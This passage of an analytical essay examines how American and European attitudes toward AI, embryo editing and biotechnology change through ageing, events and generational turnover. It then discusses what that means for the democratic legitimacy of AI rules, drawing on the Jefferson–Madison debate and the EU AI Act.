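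Two pieces of indirect evidence point in different directions. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI would improve patients' health, so their disenchantment extends to medicine, at least where AI is involved. However, the embryo-screening poll of November 2025 still found younger adults less hesitant than older ones, when the age gap on AI had already shrunk to about half its 2024 size.

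If both findings hold up, young Americans turned against AI, not technology in general. That would fit the explanations based on jobs and on AI itself better than the one based on general pessimism. Repeating Pew's six questions about goals would test this cheaply. If the under-30s of 2026 are still the most excited about stronger bodies and sharper sight, their worry is specific to AI.

### European views of biotechnology since 1991

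No American survey series on enhancement is long enough for a cohort analysis. The closest analysis is European and covers biotechnology as a whole, including genetically modified food. Rousseliere and Rousselière (2016), in *Decomposing the effects of time on the social acceptability of biotechnology*, used Eurobarometer surveys from 1991 onward to separate age (or "life-cycle") effects from period and cohort effects.

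Their models add a fourth element, the country. In a simple version with straight-line trends, the equation for country j is

Y = μⱼ + a × age + pⱼ × year + cⱼ × birth year + error

In this model, ageing has the same effect in every country (a), but each country has its own average (μⱼ), trend over time (pⱼ) and trend across cohorts (cⱼ). Adding countries does not solve the identification problem. With ten countries, the model has 21 unknown slopes, one for age, ten for period and ten for cohort. Each country's data identify only two combinations of these slopes, a − cⱼ and pⱼ + cⱼ, which gives 20 estimates for 21 unknowns. Each further country adds two unknowns and two estimates, so there is always one estimate too few.

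The countries do reveal how cohort trends differ from place to place. Suppose that approval of some technology falls by 3 points per decade of age in country A and by 1 point in country B. Then a − c is −3 in A and −1 in B, so the cohort trend must be 2 points per decade steeper in A, whatever the true effect of ageing. But the data fit each of these accounts equally well:

| Effect of ageing (a) | Cohort trend in A | Cohort trend in B |
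|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | +1 |
| −1 | +2 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | −2 |

In the top row, the age gap is entirely generational, and approval will rise in both countries as younger cohorts replace older ones. In the bottom row, people become less enthusiastic as they age, and later cohorts in B are less favourable than earlier ones.

Rousseliere and Rousselière conclude that life-cycle effects are important, and their summary gives less prominence to generational differences and events. If they are right, the views of young Europeans are a poor guide to future opinion, because those views will change as they age. They also found that the link between political affiliation and attitudes to biotechnology varied from country to country.

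That conclusion depends on whatever assumption fixed the effect of ageing. A model that treats cohorts as random departures from a flat line, as multilevel models commonly do, would tend to produce the bottom row for country A and attribute the whole age gap to life stage, even if it were generational. Rousseliere and Rousselière got similar results when they ran their models on different subsets of the data. This check guards against one odd survey or country driving the finding, but it can't test the assumption, because a rule that favours age effects in the full data will favour them in every subset too.

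Life stage is still a plausible cause. American parents' caution about embryo editing could produce a life-cycle effect, and people who buy food for children may worry more about what is in it. But views on modified crops may not carry over to embryos or brain implants, which raise different objections. The finding is best read as a reason not to assume that age gaps in this field are generational.

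### How IVF became ordinary

IVF once provoked many of the objections that embryo editing provokes now. In 1969, a Harris poll found that a majority of Americans thought IVF was against God's will. In 1978, soon after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, Gallup found that 60% favoured it. By 2024, 82% told Gallup that it was morally acceptable.

Most of the early change must have come from people changing their minds, if the two polls are at all comparable. No more than half of adults were free of the religious objection in 1969, so a rise to 60% is a gain of at least 10 points. Even if a fifth of adults were replaced in those nine years, the newcomers would have had to be at least 50 points more favourable than the people they replaced to produce that gain alone. The birth of a healthy baby is a more obvious cause. The comparison is loose, though, because someone can think a procedure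 is against God's will and still want it to be available to others.

The later rise, from 60% to 82%, is another matter. Anyone who was an adult in 1978 was at least 64 in 2024, and such people made up no more than about a quarter of adults. If nobody had ever changed their mind, the newer three quarters would need to have approved at a rate of about 89%:

0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 89 ≈ 82

Generational replacement alone could explain the change in approval after 1978. If it did, approval in 2024 would be about 60% among people over 64 and about 89% among younger adults. A much narrower gap would mean that many older people had come to approve of the procedure. National totals can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey questions also differed, as one was about whether people favoured the procedure and the other about whether it was moral.

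IVF is also a limited guide to attitudes toward enhancement because it treats infertility, which makes it more like the uses of gene editing that already have majority support. Its history doesn't show that people come to accept designing children for looks or talent. Some of the original unease about IVF also remains. In the same 2024 poll, only 49% thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF, and embryo selection produces such embryos by design.

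In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The share of Americans who wanted disease-reducing edits for their own baby was 48% both before his announcement and three years after it. When Louise Brown was born through IVF in 1978, the public could see what the procedure was for, because her parents had wanted a child and could not otherwise have had one. If Origin Genomics or a competitor ever produces a healthy child who would otherwise have had a fatal disease, that birth will be much more comparable to Brown's.

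## Whether early attitudes last, and how fast generational turnover moves opinion

IVF may have become ordinary because younger cohorts replaced older ones, but only if the younger cohorts kept the views they held when they entered adulthood. Forecasts of generational change in attitudes toward AI or human enhancement depend on the same condition.

Repeated cross-sections can't show whether individuals keep their views. Panel data can help, provided that the same people answer at least three times.

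### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two simple models of how a person's answer to a survey question changes. In the settled dispositions model, people reach adulthood with a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way. A news story or a misread question can push a particular answer off course, but the effect wears off:

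answer now = fixed personal baseline + temporary influences

In the active updating model, people have no fixed baseline. Each answer starts from the previous one, so whatever pushed them last time stays with them:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

People's answers can change under both models, and a settled disposition needn't be a strong opinion. Someone whose answers vary almost at random around a steady average fits the settled model well.

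Suppose that a woman says in 2022 that AI doesn't worry her and in 2024 that it does. Two interviews can't show which model describes her better. If she has a settled disposition, either answer might have been the unusual one, and both are equally good guides to her answer in 2026. If she has updated her view, the 2024 answer is the better guide and the 2022 answer adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey turned this into an equation for predicting the third answer in a series:

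expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are overall. The weight φ distinguishes the models because it equals 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally useful and approaches 1 if only the more recent one matters.

### Three interviews in four years

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to the General Social Survey, which has questioned national samples of Americans since 1972. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey included three panels, each interviewed three times over four years. Of the 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour tested, 75 (about 40%) showed no sign of updating. For most of the rest, φ was only slightly above 0.5.

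Kiley and Vaisey's worked example is a question about whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. They treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

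The true number is probably about twice that. If 37 people had changed their minds for good, and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147 (37 + 110). Even so, only 1.6% of the sample would have changed their minds for good over two years.

At 1.6% every two years, 0.8% of adults change their minds for good each year. If they all moved in the same direction, the national figure would move by 0.8 points a year, which is faster than generational turnover usually moves it, as the arithmetic below shows. Usually, though, people move in both directions and the changes mostly cancel out.

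Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the test with a different statistical method. They analysed the same 183 measures separately in each panel, which gave 536 sets of data. If people actively update their views, their answers should grow less alike as the time between them increases, whereas if their dispositions are settled, answers four years apart should be as similar as answers two years apart. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Among the measures that appeared in all three panels, 69 favoured settled dispositions every time and only three (reading a newspaper, going to a bar and keeping a gun at home) favoured updating every time. The gun result is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets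 rid of it, so changes in this answer should last.

Since both studies used the same people and years, the second mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one technique. Vaisey and Kiley also caution that an attitude that looked settled for four years could still change permanently if circumstances changed.

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that if everyone becomes more worried by the same amount between two interviews, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ doesn't change. This limitation is especially relevant to AI, because concern about it rose 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, by nearly the same amount at every age. A panel covering those months might have shown little updating by this test, even if millions of people had permanently changed their minds.

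### When attitudes to science form

If early experience shapes cohorts, people should update their attitudes more while they are young. The General Social Survey panels support this only in part. Of the 108 measures with any sign of updating, 22 showed consistent differences by age, and on most of those younger respondents changed more. Signs of updating disappeared after age 30 for trust in other people and for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. But on eight measures, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older respondents changed more. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that some questions don't come up until later in life.

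In a much longer study, *The development of attitudes toward science and technology*, Miller, Laspra and colleagues (2025) tracked Americans from Generation X for 33 years, starting in middle school. They found that the critical period for attitudes to science and technology comes later, in the 15 to 18 years after high school, when people study, start work and form families. Most people's attitudes then stayed stable through midlife.

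For someone who leaves school at 18, that period ends between the ages of 33 and 36. The two findings may be compatible, because children pick up views of gender roles or family at home, but most learn what science does for people like them through education and work. Miller and colleagues studied a single generation, so changes that seem to come from people's stage of life could also come from the events of those decades.

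If this finding holds for AI, everyone in Pew's under-30 group in 2026 is still forming a view. That period ends between ages 33 and 36, which the 29-year-olds will reach between 2030 and 2033 and the 18-year-olds between 2041 and 2044. A fall in concern among people in their early thirties in 2031 would then be evidence about opinions that are still forming and might change.

Work with longer panels suggests that people never stop changing altogether. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) cites a 2023 article by P. M. Lersch as showing that individuals change in adulthood, but only a little compared with the lasting differences between people. This fits the General Social Survey results reasonably well, because small changes are hard to detect within four years.

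### Opinions about something that keeps changing

Of the measures in Kiley and Vaisey's study, confidence in the federal executive branch showed the most updating. In the 2008 to 2012 panel, the president changed between the first and second interviews, and φ was 0.95. In the 2010 to 2014 panel, Barack Obama was president throughout, and φ was 0.57. This gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in how readily the two groups of respondents changed their minds. The question was worded the same way in both panels, but in the earlier one it referred to a different administration after the first interview.

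The meaning of "artificial intelligence" changes in the same way, and more often, so people with settled dispositions could give different answers about AI every year. A man who has always disliked depending on machines might be indifferent to a spelling checker, uneasy about a chatbot and alarmed by an AI supervisor. Cohorts could likewise keep their differences in how they react to new technology while their support for AI rises and falls, so a swing in the polls is not evidence that a generation has no fixed outlook.

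The other clear exception was gay rights. All six questions showed updating, during years when leading Democrats and some Republican leaders came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey think that intense public attention encourages people to reconsider, and that only a few issues can have such attention at once. AI is constantly in the news, but only 6% of voters in the poll Jain reported ranked it among their two most important issues, so by that standard it doesn't yet have the attention that gay rights had.

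The Annenberg centre interviewed the same people four months apart, and their answers about AI had a correlation of 0.64, which gives a rough idea of how settled these opinions are. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) found correlations over two years of 0.62 for people's placement of themselves as liberal or conservative and 0.81 for party identification. Americans' expectations of AI therefore seem to shift about as much in four months as their ideological labels do in two years, though the questions and answer scales differ. A third round of Annenberg interviews would help show whether most of the movement is noise around settled views, in which case the correlation should stay near 0.64 as the gap lengthens, or real change in opinion, in which case it should keep falling.

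### How fast turnover can move an average

Even if every adult's opinion were completely settled, cohort replacement would still change the national figure, at a speed that follows from simple bookkeeping. Let A be the percentage of all adults who hold some view, N the percentage among new adults and D the percentage among those who die. Let e and d be the numbers entering and dying in a year, as fractions of the adult population. After a year the new average is

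(A + e × N − d × D) ÷ (1 + e − d)

Subtracting the old average A leaves

change = [e × (N − A) + d × (A − D)] ÷ (1 + e − d)

The divisor is close enough to 1 to ignore, so turnover moves average opinion by the entry rate times the gap between newcomers and the average, plus the death rate times the gap between the average and the people dying.

The United States has roughly 265 million adults. About 4.2 million people turn 18 each year and a little over 3 million adults die, so the annual entry rate, e, is about 1.6% and the death rate, d, is about 1.15%. The table applies these rates to Pew's figures for people who feel more concerned than excited about AI. It uses the under-30s' answers for people turning 18 and the over-65s' answers for those who die. The last two rows are hypothetical.

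| | Newcomers (N) | All adults (A) | Those who die (D) | Change per year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 39 | 51 | 59 | −0.28 |
| Pew, June 2026 | 55 | 52 | 59 | −0.03 |
| A 40-point gap between young and old | 70 | 50 | 30 | +0.55 |
| The young unanimously for, the old unanimously against | 100 | 50 | 0 | +1.4 |

At the 2024 rate, generational turnover would have lowered concern by about 6 points in twenty years. Concern had risen by 14 points in the eight months after December 2022, so turnover would have needed about fifty years to reverse that rise. By 2026, young people had become so much more worried that turnover had almost no effect on overall concern.

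These estimates are rough, but better data would hardly change them. For example, the newest adults may differ from other under-30s, but if their true figure were 5 points higher, the yearly change would move by only 0.08 points. The formula also leaves out migration, which brings in new adults of all ages. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, adds the condition that people who die must hold the same opinions, on average, as survivors in their birth cohort. This won't be exactly true if poorer people, who tend to die younger, also feel differently about AI.

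The last row of the table gives an upper limit on how fast generational turnover can move opinion. If opinion moves by 2 points a year for several years, turnover alone can't be responsible, whatever the ages of the people involved.

### Splitting a trend into turnover and changed minds

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, whose study of the Nineteenth Amendment with Chen followed women's voting by cohort, also developed a method for dividing a past trend into cohort replacement and within-cohort change. It requires only repeated cross-sections. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, describe the steps:

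- Fit a straight-line model that predicts each person's answer from the survey year and the person's birth year.
- Multiply the slope for survey year by the number of years between the first and last surveys. This is the within-cohort change.
- Multiply the slope for birth year by the rise in the average birth year of the people surveyed. This is the contribution of cohort replacement.

Suppose that support for a policy rises by 0.3 points per year within each birth cohort, and is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. Suppose also that the population's average birth year rises by 8 years over a decade. Within-cohort change then adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points and cohort replacement adds 0.5 × 8 = 4 points, for a total rise of 7 points.

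The method gets around the identification problem only by leaving part of it unsolved. If a, p and c are the slopes for age, period and cohort, the slope for survey year is a + p and the slope for birth year is c − a. The data determine both, so separating them requires no further assumption. But as Kranjac and Wagmiller point out, both include the effect of ageing. If people become less tolerant as they grow older, some of the apparent contribution of cohort replacement comes from a difference between young and old that will exist in every generation.

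*Where does social change come from?* (Firebaugh, 1992) applied this kind of decomposition to American attitudes toward gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Turnover and individual change both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views, but turnover contributed steadily while individual change contributed erratically from one survey to the next.

Keskintürk's version compares each cohort with itself in the next survey period instead of fitting straight lines, then calculates how much of the change came from cohorts growing, shrinking, arriving or disappearing. A small third term covers cohorts that change in both size and opinion. Keskintürk's example is support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from 37% in the early 1970s to 16% in the early 1990s. Over the four five-year steps, changes in the mix of cohorts account for 11.4 points of the fall and within-cohort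 change for 9.1. At each step, changes in the mix removed between 1.8 and 4.5 points, and within-cohort change between 0.5 and 4.3.

### Issues that changed through replacement

Hout reviewed 283 measures of American attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey had included at least four times over at least twenty years. He compared how much birth year and survey year each helped explain people's answers. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 195 of the measures (69%).

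That is strong evidence that cohorts differ, but it doesn't mean that replacement caused 69% of the change in American opinion. Hout measured the spread between cohorts, which can differ widely even if the national average barely moved. His cohorts also span more than a century of births, while his surveys span only 46 years, so the cohorts had longer to grow apart. He did divide births and surveys into the same number of categories, which removes the simplest form of this advantage.

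American attitudes to sex before marriage liberalised almost entirely because younger cohorts replaced older ones. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Hout found no significant change within cohorts over the following decades. Cohorts born after 1954 held much the same views as those born in 1954, so replacement stops changing national opinion once the older cohorts have died.

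Assisted dying seems to have followed the same path. Allen Downey, who writes about statistics, modelled answers to whether doctors should be allowed to end the life of an incurable patient who asks them to. More than 40% of the earliest cohorts are opposed, compared with 20% of those born in 2006. In his model, differences between cohorts account for the whole national decline in opposition since 1990, and the period effect has if anything pushed opposition up. He found a similar pattern with social trust. The share who think most people can be trusted is about 30 points lower in the latest cohorts than in those born in the 1940s, with almost no period effect.

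Downey's models separate only cohort and period effects, so any effect of ageing is attributed to one of them. He suggests that the pattern on assisted dying may arise because people take their moral baseline from the laws they encounter when young. If he is right, the rules governments now make for AI or embryo selection could shape the opinions of people who grow up under them. This is conjecture, as he acknowledges of his explanations in general.

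### Issues on which people changed their minds

Same-sex marriage is the best-known exception. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, reports that 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry in 1988 and 59.2% thought so in 2016, a rise of 1.7 points a year. Lee and Mutz (2018) cite an NBC News/Wall Street Journal series that rose by 29 points in 11 years, or 2.6 points a year, much faster than turnover could produce. They also cite a Pew series that rose by 19 points in 14 years, which is close to the most turnover could produce. The measured speed depends on the poll and the years it covers.

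Kranjac and Wagmiller used Firebaugh's method on a related question, whether sexual relations between adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all". Agreement rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They split the years into three periods, and the table gives the points that each source contributed. (The total rises for the last two periods follow from their percentages.)

| Period | Total rise | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement |
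|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | about 17 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about 27 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The columns don't add up exactly because straight lines fit the data imperfectly. Replacement contributed between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year throughout, as expected from the formula for a large but not extreme gap between generations. Within-cohort change went from about −0.3 points a year to +0.9 and then +1.3. Before 1991, the arrival of more tolerant cohorts barely changed the national figures, because the cohorts already in the survey were becoming less tolerant at about the same pace.

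When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the replacement effect over the whole period shrank by 46%. Nearly half of the apparent generational difference in tolerance is therefore associated with measurable differences between the cohorts, such as longer schooling. The estimate of within-cohort change hardly moved.

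Marijuana is a harder case because the studies disagree. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that views of legalisation changed mainly through cohort replacement between 2006 and 2014. Hout found that support fell in every cohort during the 1980s, then rose from 17% of adults in 1987 to 67% in 2018, about 1.6 points a year. Turnover could have come close to that rate only if almost every new adult had been in favour and almost everyone who died had been opposed. Hout also found that people born after the 1950s differ little from those born in 1954, so most of the rise must have come from people changing their minds. The limitation of φ may explain the disagreement, because Kiley and Vaisey's test would have missed the rise if support grew by a similar amount among most people.

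Neither process has produced that kind of lasting trend in attitudes toward abortion. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026) found very small differences between generations but larger swings between survey years. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, and more conservative again in the early 2000s, then drifted toward the most liberal point of the series in 2022. Settled dispositions can produce swings like these, since under that model events can move everyone for a time before they return to their baselines.

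American concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to between 50% and 52% in every Pew survey from 2023 to 2026, and so far it has not fallen back. Either people updated their views, or new developments have renewed a temporary rise in concern each year. Both explanations fit the figures so far, but under the second, concern would fall if AI became routine.

### Which kind of issue AI might be

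Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey studied why opinion changes through generational replacement on some issues and through people changing their minds on others. They used 56 questions from the World Values Survey in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and asked 802 people online how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each one. On the more sensitive questions, such as euthanasia and abortion, birth year alone explained more of the variation in answers, and large changes in opinion tended to come through replacement. Views of institutions and child-rearing more often changed within cohorts. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that people rarely revise opinions they don't discuss, either because the opinions are central to their outlook or because they never learn what others think.

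The effect was modest, and the measure has the same drawback as Hout's: it gives the share of explained variation, not the share of change. On homosexuality in the United States, birth year alone accounted for about 67% of the explained variation, yet Kranjac and Wagmiller's decomposition attributes most of the change to shifts among people already surveyed. If two cohorts always stand 40 points apart, birth year will look very important even if both have moved 20 points in the same direction.

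With that caution, the finding suggests that opinion on AI and on human enhancement may change in different ways. People talk about AI at work and at school, and their opinions of it are linked to their trust in companies and governments, so it has more in common with the issues on which people change their minds during their lives. Selecting embryos for intelligence is probably harder to discuss casually, and it touches on abortion, disability and religion. Attitudes to it may therefore change more slowly and depend more on younger generations replacing older ones.

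### Why a straight-line forecast works until it doesn't

Fosse and Winship note that forecasts that simply extend the straight lines are free of the identification problem, so an analyst can make them without knowing whether age, period or cohort is responsible for a trend. The invented table of worry about a new technology shows why. In 2020, 46% of people born in 1980, then aged 40, were worried, as were 34% of people born in 2000, then aged 20.

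In the events account, each decade of news adds 8 points to the share of people who are worried, and each cohort is 6 points less worried than the one born ten years earlier. This account predicts that in 2030, 54% of people born in 1980 will be worried, along with 34 + 8 − 6 = 36% of the new 20-year-olds, born in 2010. In the ageing account, each decade of life adds 8 points, and each cohort is 2 points more worried than the previous one was at the same age. This account also predicts 54% for people born in 1980, who will be ten years older, and 34 + 2 = 36% for the new 20-year-olds.

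The forecasts agree because moving from one account to the other adds some number v to the age and cohort slopes and subtracts v from the period slope. This changes any prediction by v × (age + birth year − year), which is always zero because age plus birth year equals the year, in the future as in the past.

Suppose the alarming news stops in 2020. The change of 8 points per decade then stops under the events account but continues under the ageing account, in which the news never had any effect.

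| Percentage worried in 2030 | Born 1980 | Born 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All trends continue, either account | 54 | 36 |
| The news stops, events account | 46 | 28 |
| The news stops, ageing account | 54 | 36 |

The two accounts now differ by 8 points for both cohorts, and an analyst could not have told from the data up to 2020 which forecast to believe. Analysts need to know the causes of a trend only once one of those causes stops.

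Opinion trends can speed up or stall. Extending the 1973–1991 trend on same-sex relationships would have predicted that about 21% of Americans would fully accept them by 2018, but the actual figure was 58%. On gender roles, each cohort born up to 1966 rejected the idea of the male breadwinner more firmly than the one before it, but Hout shows that cohorts born over the next thirty years held almost the same views as each other. Extending the earlier trend would have overestimated how egalitarian these later cohorts were. Hout recommends using linear models of cohorts and periods with caution, "if at all".

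Firebaugh contrasts steady generational turnover with erratic change in individuals' views. Analysts can predict only the effect of turnover, which is the smaller part of opinion change. They know roughly how many people will die and turn 18 over the next ten years, and the resulting shift in concern about AI is probably less than 3 points in either direction. People changing their minds have moved the same figure by 14 points in eight months, and demographic data can't predict the next such shift.

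The predictable part also becomes less certain over longer periods, because the formula needs a figure for the attitudes of new adults, who make up a growing share of the public. Pew's 2024 survey implied that new adults would gradually make the country calmer about AI, while its 2026 survey implied that they would make almost no difference. At an entry rate of 1.6% a year, roughly a third of American adults in 2046 will be people who are now under 18 or not yet born, the youngest of them born in 2028.

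## What changing opinion means for the legitimacy of AI governance

Roughly a third of the people who will be American adults in 2046 are now under 18 or not yet born. Today's voters and officials are already making decisions about AI that those people will live under. Whether they will have a moral duty to obey those decisions is a question of democratic legitimacy.

Surveys measure public support, but they can't settle whether a decision is legitimate, because legitimacy is a judgement about what is right. A government can collect an unpopular tax legitimately, and a law that strips a small minority of its property is wrong even if most people like it.

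Polls can still supply facts that judgements of legitimacy depend on. If a minister defends a rule by claiming that the public wants it, a poll can show that the public doesn't. Polls can also show when the people who will live longest with a decision are the ones most opposed to it, as with letting AI select military targets. Their opposition doesn't make such a policy illegitimate, but anyone defending it to a 20-year-old will need a better argument than majority support.

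### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* makes the classic case that only the living can bind the living. Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take its produce without owning it.

Jefferson's argument starts with a single landholder. When the man dies, his claim to the land ends, and whoever takes it next does so under society's rules. He therefore has no natural right to burden the land with debts beyond his lifetime. If he did, he could spend the produce of several generations in advance. A society has only the combined rights of its members, so a whole generation has no right to leave such debts either. Jefferson compared two successive generations to two independent nations.

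Because people are born and die every day, Jefferson needed to choose a date at which one generation gives way to another. He chose the point at which half of the adults alive at the time of a decision would be dead. Using a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon, he constructed a society with 23,994 births a year and 348,417 people over 21, and calculated that half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should expire then, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

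In a population of constant size, once half of the adults who were alive when a decision was made have died, half of the living adults came of age too late to vote on it. That happened quickly in Jefferson's society, where 10,675 people, or 3.1% of the adult population, came of age each year. The American figure is now about 1.6%. The median American adult is about 48 and can expect to live about another 33 years, so letting a law stand until half of the original adults have died would now mean keeping it for about that long. Rules about AI will need revising much sooner.

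Jefferson's rule also does little for any particular newcomer. A person who turns 18 the day after a vote had no say in it, yet the law would bind them for decades. The rule does prevent a society in which most adults live under a law they never had a chance to vote on.

Jefferson argued that a new generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is not equivalent to having those laws expire. The people can't all assemble, he wrote, their representation is unequal, and factions, bribery and private interests stand in the way. If a law has an expiry date, its supporters have to overcome these obstacles to renew it, instead of its opponents having to overcome them to repeal it.

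### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison called the idea a great one but argued against most of it. He divided the acts of a society into constitutions, laws containing promises that the legislature can't revoke (such as debts), and ordinary laws.

Madison argued, against Jefferson, that a constitution that expired every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age. It would encourage factions, and the country would have no government if nobody renewed the constitution in time. The living benefit from improvements the dead made, and some debts, such as those for repelling an invasion, are for the good of people not yet born. Obligations can therefore pass from one generation to the next, provided the living are not charged more than they received from the dead. If ordinary laws expired, so would most property rights, and people would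 fight over how to replace them. Madison added that the obstacles Jefferson said made a law hard to repeal would make it equally hard to renew.

His alternative was tacit assent, in which people accept a law if they don't object to it. Without this assumption, he thought, people born into a society would not be bound by its majority when they came of age, unless each of them expressly agreed to majority rule or everyone voted for every law again. He asked, "On what principle does the voice of the majority bind the minority?" Majority rule itself needs some earlier agreement behind it.

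Tacit assent seems the weaker half of Madison's case, although he relied on it most. People who don't object to a law may not know about it, or may see no way to change it. Silence is better evidence of consent when objecting is easy and could succeed, so Madison's argument holds only where Jefferson was wrong about repeal. Madison's comparison of debits and advances is more useful because it also covers people who can't consent at all.

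Jefferson and Madison were closer than this suggests. *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan, 1993) says the idea that the earth belongs to the living was already commonplace. Madison ended by saying he would be glad to see the United States announce Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation" that would stop it from imposing unjust burdens on its successors, though he had little hope that this would happen.

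### Binding the future on purpose

Some defenders of constitutions think a people may deliberately make a decision hard to reverse. They compare this to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Similarly, a people that expects to be tempted to restrict speech puts free speech beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. On this view, a legislature that wants to keep AI from deciding criminal guilt should entrench a ban early, before courts have bought the systems and companies depend on selling them.

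Ulysses tied only himself to the mast, and he knew what the Sirens would do. Voters in 2026 who entrench rules about AI would be binding people born in 2030, who will probably know much more about AI than today's voters do. An entrenched rule is easier to justify to those people if it protects their power to choose, as a guarantee of elections does, than if it makes the choice for them, as a permanent list of tasks for AI would.

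A ban on an irreversible step can be only partly undone. A later majority can lift the ban but could not reverse the step, which is a good reason to start with the ban. But if a country forbids embryo editing for twenty years, some children will be born with fatal diseases that editing might have prevented, and lifting the ban afterwards will not help them.

### A say for everyone affected

Another view is that a decision is legitimate only if everyone it affects has a say in it. The UK Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) makes this argument for lowering the voting age, on the grounds that today's decisions will affect young people's "entire lives". The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (March 2026) calls for those most affected by long-term decisions to take part in making them. It also concedes that future generations "cannot vote or speak for themselves".

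Taken literally, the principle would invalidate every existing electorate. American rules on AI affect people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections. Future people may also vastly outnumber the living, so if their interests could be counted as votes, the living might always be outvoted. Decisions about embryo selection even determine who will exist to be affected by them.

A weaker but more workable principle is that the more a decision affects people who can't vote on it, the more its makers owe those people a justification. Legitimacy would then depend less on votes and more on the reasons given for the decision.

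### Fair procedure and public reasons

On a procedural view, a decision is legitimate if an authorised body makes it after a fair hearing and gives reasons that people can examine and challenge, whatever the polls show. People accept this from courts, which are supposed to ignore public opinion when deciding cases.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly works this way. It bans some uses of AI outright and puts strict requirements on others, called high-risk, in areas such as hiring, policing and access to public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), adding a use to the high-risk list requires a demonstrable risk comparable to that of the uses already on it, "not merely technological novelty or public concern". A 16-point rise in worry among the young would therefore not be enough to change the list.

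The Commission gathered evidence for that report from member states, a public consultation and a database of 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 56 from civil society organisations and 5 from consumer organisations. The published breakdown groups respondents by role and doesn't include age.

Around 20% of respondents suggested changes to the high-risk list, and slightly more than 10% suggested new bans. The Commission counted people who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, which is a modern version of Madison's tacit assent. The inference is shaky because the consultation was mainly about how to implement the rules, and many respondents may have had nothing to say about the lists. Even when a consultation is open to everyone, most responses can come from those with the staff to take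 part.

### How hard each choice is to undo

These views matter most when a choice is hard to reverse, and decisions about technology differ greatly in this respect.

| Choice | What a later majority can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on deploying AI | Amend or repeal the rules | The spread of systems already in use, including models that people have downloaded |
| Handing public decisions to AI systems | Give the decisions back to people | Harm from past decisions, and the loss of officials who knew how to make them |
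| Heritable genetic changes | Forbid further changes | The genes of people already born, which their children may inherit |

Deployment rules are the easiest to change. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it less than two years later. Under any of the four views, a new voter has little reason to complain about a rule that the next parliament can change.

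The absence of a rule can be harder to undo. The Omnibus moved the start of the requirements for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Except for systems intended for public authorities, those on the market before the new date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The delay gave companies sixteen more months to release systems that may stay outside the requirements for years.

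Handing decisions about welfare, licences or policing to an AI system is formally just as reversible, since a parliament can take them back. But by then the office may no longer employ anyone who can judge a claim, and most of the evidence about how well the system works may come from the system itself. Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is not equivalent to having it expire, and his argument is stronger here than for ordinary laws. An office could reduce the problem by keeping trained staff and having them decide a random sample of cases, which would also give later voters something to compare the system with.

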